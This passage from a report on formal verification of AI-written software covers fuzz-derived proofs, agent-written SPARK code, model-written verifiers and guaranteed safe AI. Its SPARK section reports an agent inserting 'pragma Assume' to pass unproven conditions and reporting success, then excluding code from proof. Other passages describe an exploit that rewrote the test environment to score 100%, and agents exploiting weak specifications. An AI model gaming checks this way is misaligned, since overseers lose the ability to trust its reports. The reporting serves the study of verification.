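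Keeping the tests secret helps even if the agent may try repeatedly. If the agent learns only whether each candidate passed the whole set, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates passes despite a failure rate of *p* or more is at most *k*(1 − *p*)^*n*. This bounds the failure rate at about (3 + ln *k*)/*n*. For 1,000 candidates and 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.33%, roughly three times the bound for a single attempt. The calculation no longer applies once the agent learns which inputs failed. A relying party that wants to quote a failure rate should draw fresh tests after the program is final and use them once.

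### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

*Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers are designed to find strange inputs, so their inputs aren't a sample of real use and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply. A crash is solid evidence of a bug, but a month without one is hard to interpret.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. The work by Anthropic and the company Theorem mentioned at the start of this report, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents, used these entry points as the starting point for proofs. A fuzz test checks that the program survives one input. The corresponding theorem covers every input *x* up to a limit:

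size(*x*) < 64 MB ⇒ program *B* exits normally on *x*

Here *B* is the compiled program, and a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length at about 180 million lines. It gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight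 lines of proof per line of code in the CompCert compiler and describes that effort as limiting how much software people verify. The units differ, but writing 33 lines by hand for every instruction in an image decoder would have been impractical.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not revealed. One was a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others were errors in logic. A proof attempt can find such bugs because it has to deal with every path through the code, including paths that a fuzzer is extremely unlikely to reach. A relying party can't tell from the count alone how many of the bugs an attacker could use, but the count is good evidence that these libraries were less reliable than people would have inferred from a clean fuzzing record.

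Anthropic states several limits on the theorems. They cover only the listed entry points, so a function that no fuzz test calls may still crash. They also assume a model in which each program runs on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with one thread, a fixed memory budget and all its libraries built in. The model does not cover misbehaving hardware.

A normal exit is also a weak requirement. The faulty list function never crashes, so it would satisfy such a theorem even though it returns 0 for −4, −2 and −9. Anthropic and Theorem went further in two cases. They proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. They also had Claude write an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it matches the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter.

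That second proof also needed tests, because CPython's behavior has no complete written definition to prove anything against. The two interpreters ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. The remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The tests check the specification against CPython's behavior, and the proof shows that the new interpreter follows the specification.

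Others can re-check only some of the results. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, the specifications it could not prove, and the previously unpublished trusted components. If a library needed a patch, its proof covers the patched version, so anyone running the old version has no proof. The program's hash in an evidence bundle would make this mismatch obvious.

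Few servers or laptops use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's report, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 processors. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used, so the limitation to RISC-V may not last long.

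### Defects that a proof leaves in place

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 77,700-line collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proofs. The collection includes encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. The prover, GNATprove, confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

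For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For most of the rest, including every connection protocol, they show only that the code never overflows, reads outside its memory or uses an uninitialized value. The prover did not detect two bugs in that second group.

One error was in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The code packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. It passed the official test values for that version, and only the test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

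The other was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each session key is a hash of four items joined in a fixed order:

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ session identifier)

The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The opening handshake still worked because it depends only on *H*. The error appeared when the first encrypted packet reached OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had tested its code only against itself, both ends would have derived the same wrong key and communicated without error.

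Neither bug contradicts a proof, since nobody had specified what the encoder or the key formula should compute. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their documents, which would turn such mistakes into failed proofs.

A third problem was the agent's behavior. When it could not prove some conditions in another encryption scheme, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it. The agent then excluded code from the proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, describes an agent that gave up on a proof and added annotations throughout the code to declare the failed checks justified.

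Philipp relies on instructions and human review here because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof. A company could do a little better by having the build list every exclusion and compare the list with an approved one, as it would for axioms in Lean.

Philipp estimates that this way of working takes 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. The estimate is based only on FrodoKEM, which took a junior developer about six weeks (240 working hours) by hand and about six hours of human supervision with the agent. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and one scheme and one junior developer are too little evidence for a stronger claim.

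Fuzzing can also find faults that a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. A Claude agent fuzzed the library over a weekend, in 105 million runs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs in places the proofs don't cover, including one in Lean's runtime system, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

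The theorem would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee any compression. It also doesn't constrain what the decompressor does with a damaged file that the compressor never produced, which is the kind of file an attacker would send.

### Verifiers that a model writes

Most tasks that people give to AI agents, such as cancelling a customer's booking, have no formal specification. To check whether an agent completed such a task correctly, evaluations use small programs that inspect the result and return PASS or FAIL. These programs are verifiers in this report's sense, but they are seldom sound.

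*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that even carefully reviewed tests have faults. When 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches. One exploit scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify and accepted the results without checking them. A company that runs a producer's tests should therefore run them in an environment that the producer's code can't change.

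Veritas has a coding agent write the verifier. This agent sees the task and the starting state but no solution or attempt, and it gets three kinds of help. The first is a list of what the verifier will be able to observe, with a rule that the final state outranks messages from the agent being tested, because that agent can claim to have canceled a booking when the database shows it didn't. The second is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, since a task description rarely mentions every obligation. The third is a set of nine short principles, such as checking the type of an error and not its exact wording.

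Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of the official verifiers. They first removed tasks on which the official verifier failed a set of checks, such as whether it accepts the reference solution and whether three runs agree. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A missing verdict counts as an error. All systems in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

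| Benchmark | Tasks | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 138 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 33 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific tasks) | 39 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

If half of the attempts should pass, a κ of 0.787 means about 89% of the verdicts match, and 0.465 means about 73%. The lower figures are the better guide to new tasks, because Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas using the first two benchmarks and added the other two afterward.

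When the ordinary coding agents delivered a working verifier, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. But the attempts in this experiment weren't designed to fool the verifier. For the software issues, they were the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. An agent that optimizes against a generated verifier would search for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the κ values don't measure how many there are. Such a verifier is useful for sorting attempts and choosing which ones a person should review. A registry could list it for that purpose, with its error rates, but shouldn't accept its PASS as a substitute for a proof or a careful test.

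### The dispute over "verified"

The first argument for making proof the standard for machine-written code is that there is so much of it. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000, and objects that nobody was formally verifying it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof the model produces.

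The position paper *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* proposes that benchmarks for coding models require proofs. It compared models released up to April 2026 on 20 tasks from Verina, the Lean benchmark described earlier, and found that pass rates were 75 to 95 percentage points lower for proofs than for tests. Those numbers are now out of date, as Claude Opus 5.5 has since proved every theorem that Serbanuta and colleagues derived from VeriContest. This makes the proposal more practical, because anyone ordering software would have had little use for a requirement that nearly every model failed.

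Proof attempts also find bugs that reviewers overlook. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. In a much larger project, *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. To prove something about a function, the agent has to work out what it does in every odd case, such as when a number is one larger than the C code can hold.

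Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, accepts most of this but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". Anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the input it describes, but a claim of verification covers all inputs, and any mistake in the trusted base, which is hard to review, can invalidate it. Keles wants people to write instead that they verified specific properties of a program, and to list what they trusted.

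Keles adds that reputation used to fill this gap. When researchers announced a verified compiler, readers assumed that the theorem was worth proving, because the work took years, experts reviewed it and others built on it. Those systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the same few experts can examine.

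Comparing proofs with bug reports is a little unfair to proofs, because a bug report is a much weaker claim. It needs only one failing input, whereas no number of passing tests can establish that a program has no bugs. It is fairer to compare "verified" with "passed all tests", and a reader has just as much trouble judging whether the tests were any good. But Keles is right that a relying party learns almost nothing from the word "verified" alone. In experiments described earlier, programs that had passed a verifier still failed hidden tests.

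Tolmach and Klaus are concerned that when a language model reads a program and writes its own version in a formal language, the proof is about that version rather than the program. The SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading language models, formal models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real system.

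Their preferred remedy is a mechanical translator that follows a defined meaning of the source language. Fixing a bug in the translator corrects every program it translates, whereas a model's mistakes have to be fixed one program at a time. A remedy that takes less work is to compare the program with its formal version on generated inputs, as *SWE-Proof* does. Andrews and Zhang did this before every proof, with tens of thousands of inputs per function, and then had a second agent review the work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed that review, and the project had covered 16% of CPython.

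Proofs about compiled programs avoid the translation problem, but Keles considers this only a small part of the solution, because the models of the processor and of Linux are large and also need to be checked.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Keles's essay suggests. Keles is optimistic about formal verification, and Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells it. The five-part claim from the beginning of this report already contains most of what they ask for. They still disagree about how far a proof requirement should extend. For properties such as freedom from crashes, where one specification fits thousands of programs and the time needed has fallen to a few weeks for 123 libraries, it is becoming hard to justify shipping critical code without a proof. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seat, for which no formula exists. Requiring a proof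 that an interface is pleasant to use would only lead people to prove some other property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed to extend this kind of certificate from programs to AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
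- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The certificate may give an upper limit on a probability, such as the chance of a forbidden outcome. The structure is the same as for the list function, except that the world model replaces the model of the processor.

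Most of the objections concern that replacement. Engineers design a processor to follow a written standard, so a model of it can be short and testable, but nobody designed a human body or an economy that way. If an AI system controls an insulin pump, a proof can show that its software never delivers more than a set dose in an hour. Proving that the patient comes to no harm would require a model of how that patient responds to food, illness and other drugs, and any error in the model could make the proof worthless. Even chip designers combine proofs with a great deal of testing.

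Human aims are no easier to write down. A specification that lists forbidden harms will leave some out, and a capable system that optimizes within the rules may find the omissions. Coding agents already do this on a small scale when they exploit a weak postcondition.

One reply is that a world model need not be accurate if it is pessimistic, like SafeJIT's model of the operating system. This works when the system has few ways to affect the world. The more it can do, the more a pessimistic model has to allow for, until no useful action is provably safe.

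The essay *How to solve secure program synthesis* describes a narrower aim, which is to prove properties of the programs that an AI system writes rather than of the system itself. People keep adding desired properties, and the system keeps changing the software until it provably has them, whether or not the model is well-intentioned. The essay presents this as one part of a broader effort to control the output of language models by formal means. This approach needs no world model as long as the properties concern only the software, and it is the part of the larger proposal that existing tools can support. For example, it is feasible to prove that a program never sends a password over the network, and that proof is useful even if nobody ever specifies what it means for an AI system to be safe.

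### Combining proof, tests and review

The sensible unit for choosing evidence is the property, because a single program usually needs several kinds. Suppose a shop orders a feature from an agent that pays refunds to customers. The team could go through these steps:

1. List the required properties separately, including the ones that no tool can check.
2. Ask for a proof of each property that the team can state as conditions on inputs and outputs. Try the specification on right and wrong answers first.
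3. If a proof concerns a model or a translation, run it and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.
4. Fuzz the finished program, concentrating on the parts outside the proofs, such as runtime systems and network code.
5. Test every connection to another system against an implementation that the agent didn't write.
6. For anything the team can only measure, draw fresh cases from real use after the program is final, and record the number of cases along with the result.
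7. Have people review what is left, together with the specifications and every exclusion from the proofs.
8. Enter each property in the bundle as its own claim, with its own verifier and assumptions.

For the refund feature, the result might look like this:

| Property | Main evidence | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| A refund never exceeds the original payment | Proof | Examples with partial refunds and several currencies |
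| No request can crash the service | Proof about the compiled program | Fuzzing of the parts outside the model |
| The bank accepts the messages | Tests against the bank's own test system | Whether the test system matches the live one |
| The service reads customers' emails correctly at least 99.9% of the time | 3,000 fresh emails with no error | Whether the emails are typical of the whole year |
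| Customers understand the confirmation | Trials with real people | Complaints after release |

An AI reviewer can help with the seventh step, but its opinion shouldn't be the only evidence for a property. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) lists what each technique produces and where it is weak, and notes that language-model agents offer counterexamples and explanations but make things up. A counterexample from an agent is still valuable because the team can run it.

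A test sometimes fails on a property that has been proved. Either the test's expected answer or an assumption behind the proof is wrong. The team should suspend the claim and check the specification first, since it is the quickest part to run on the failing input. If the specification rejects the program's output, the fault is in the model, the translation, the compiler or the checker, and other programs that share the faulty component may have the same problem. If the specification accepts the output, the proof was valid but the specification did not state what the team wanted.
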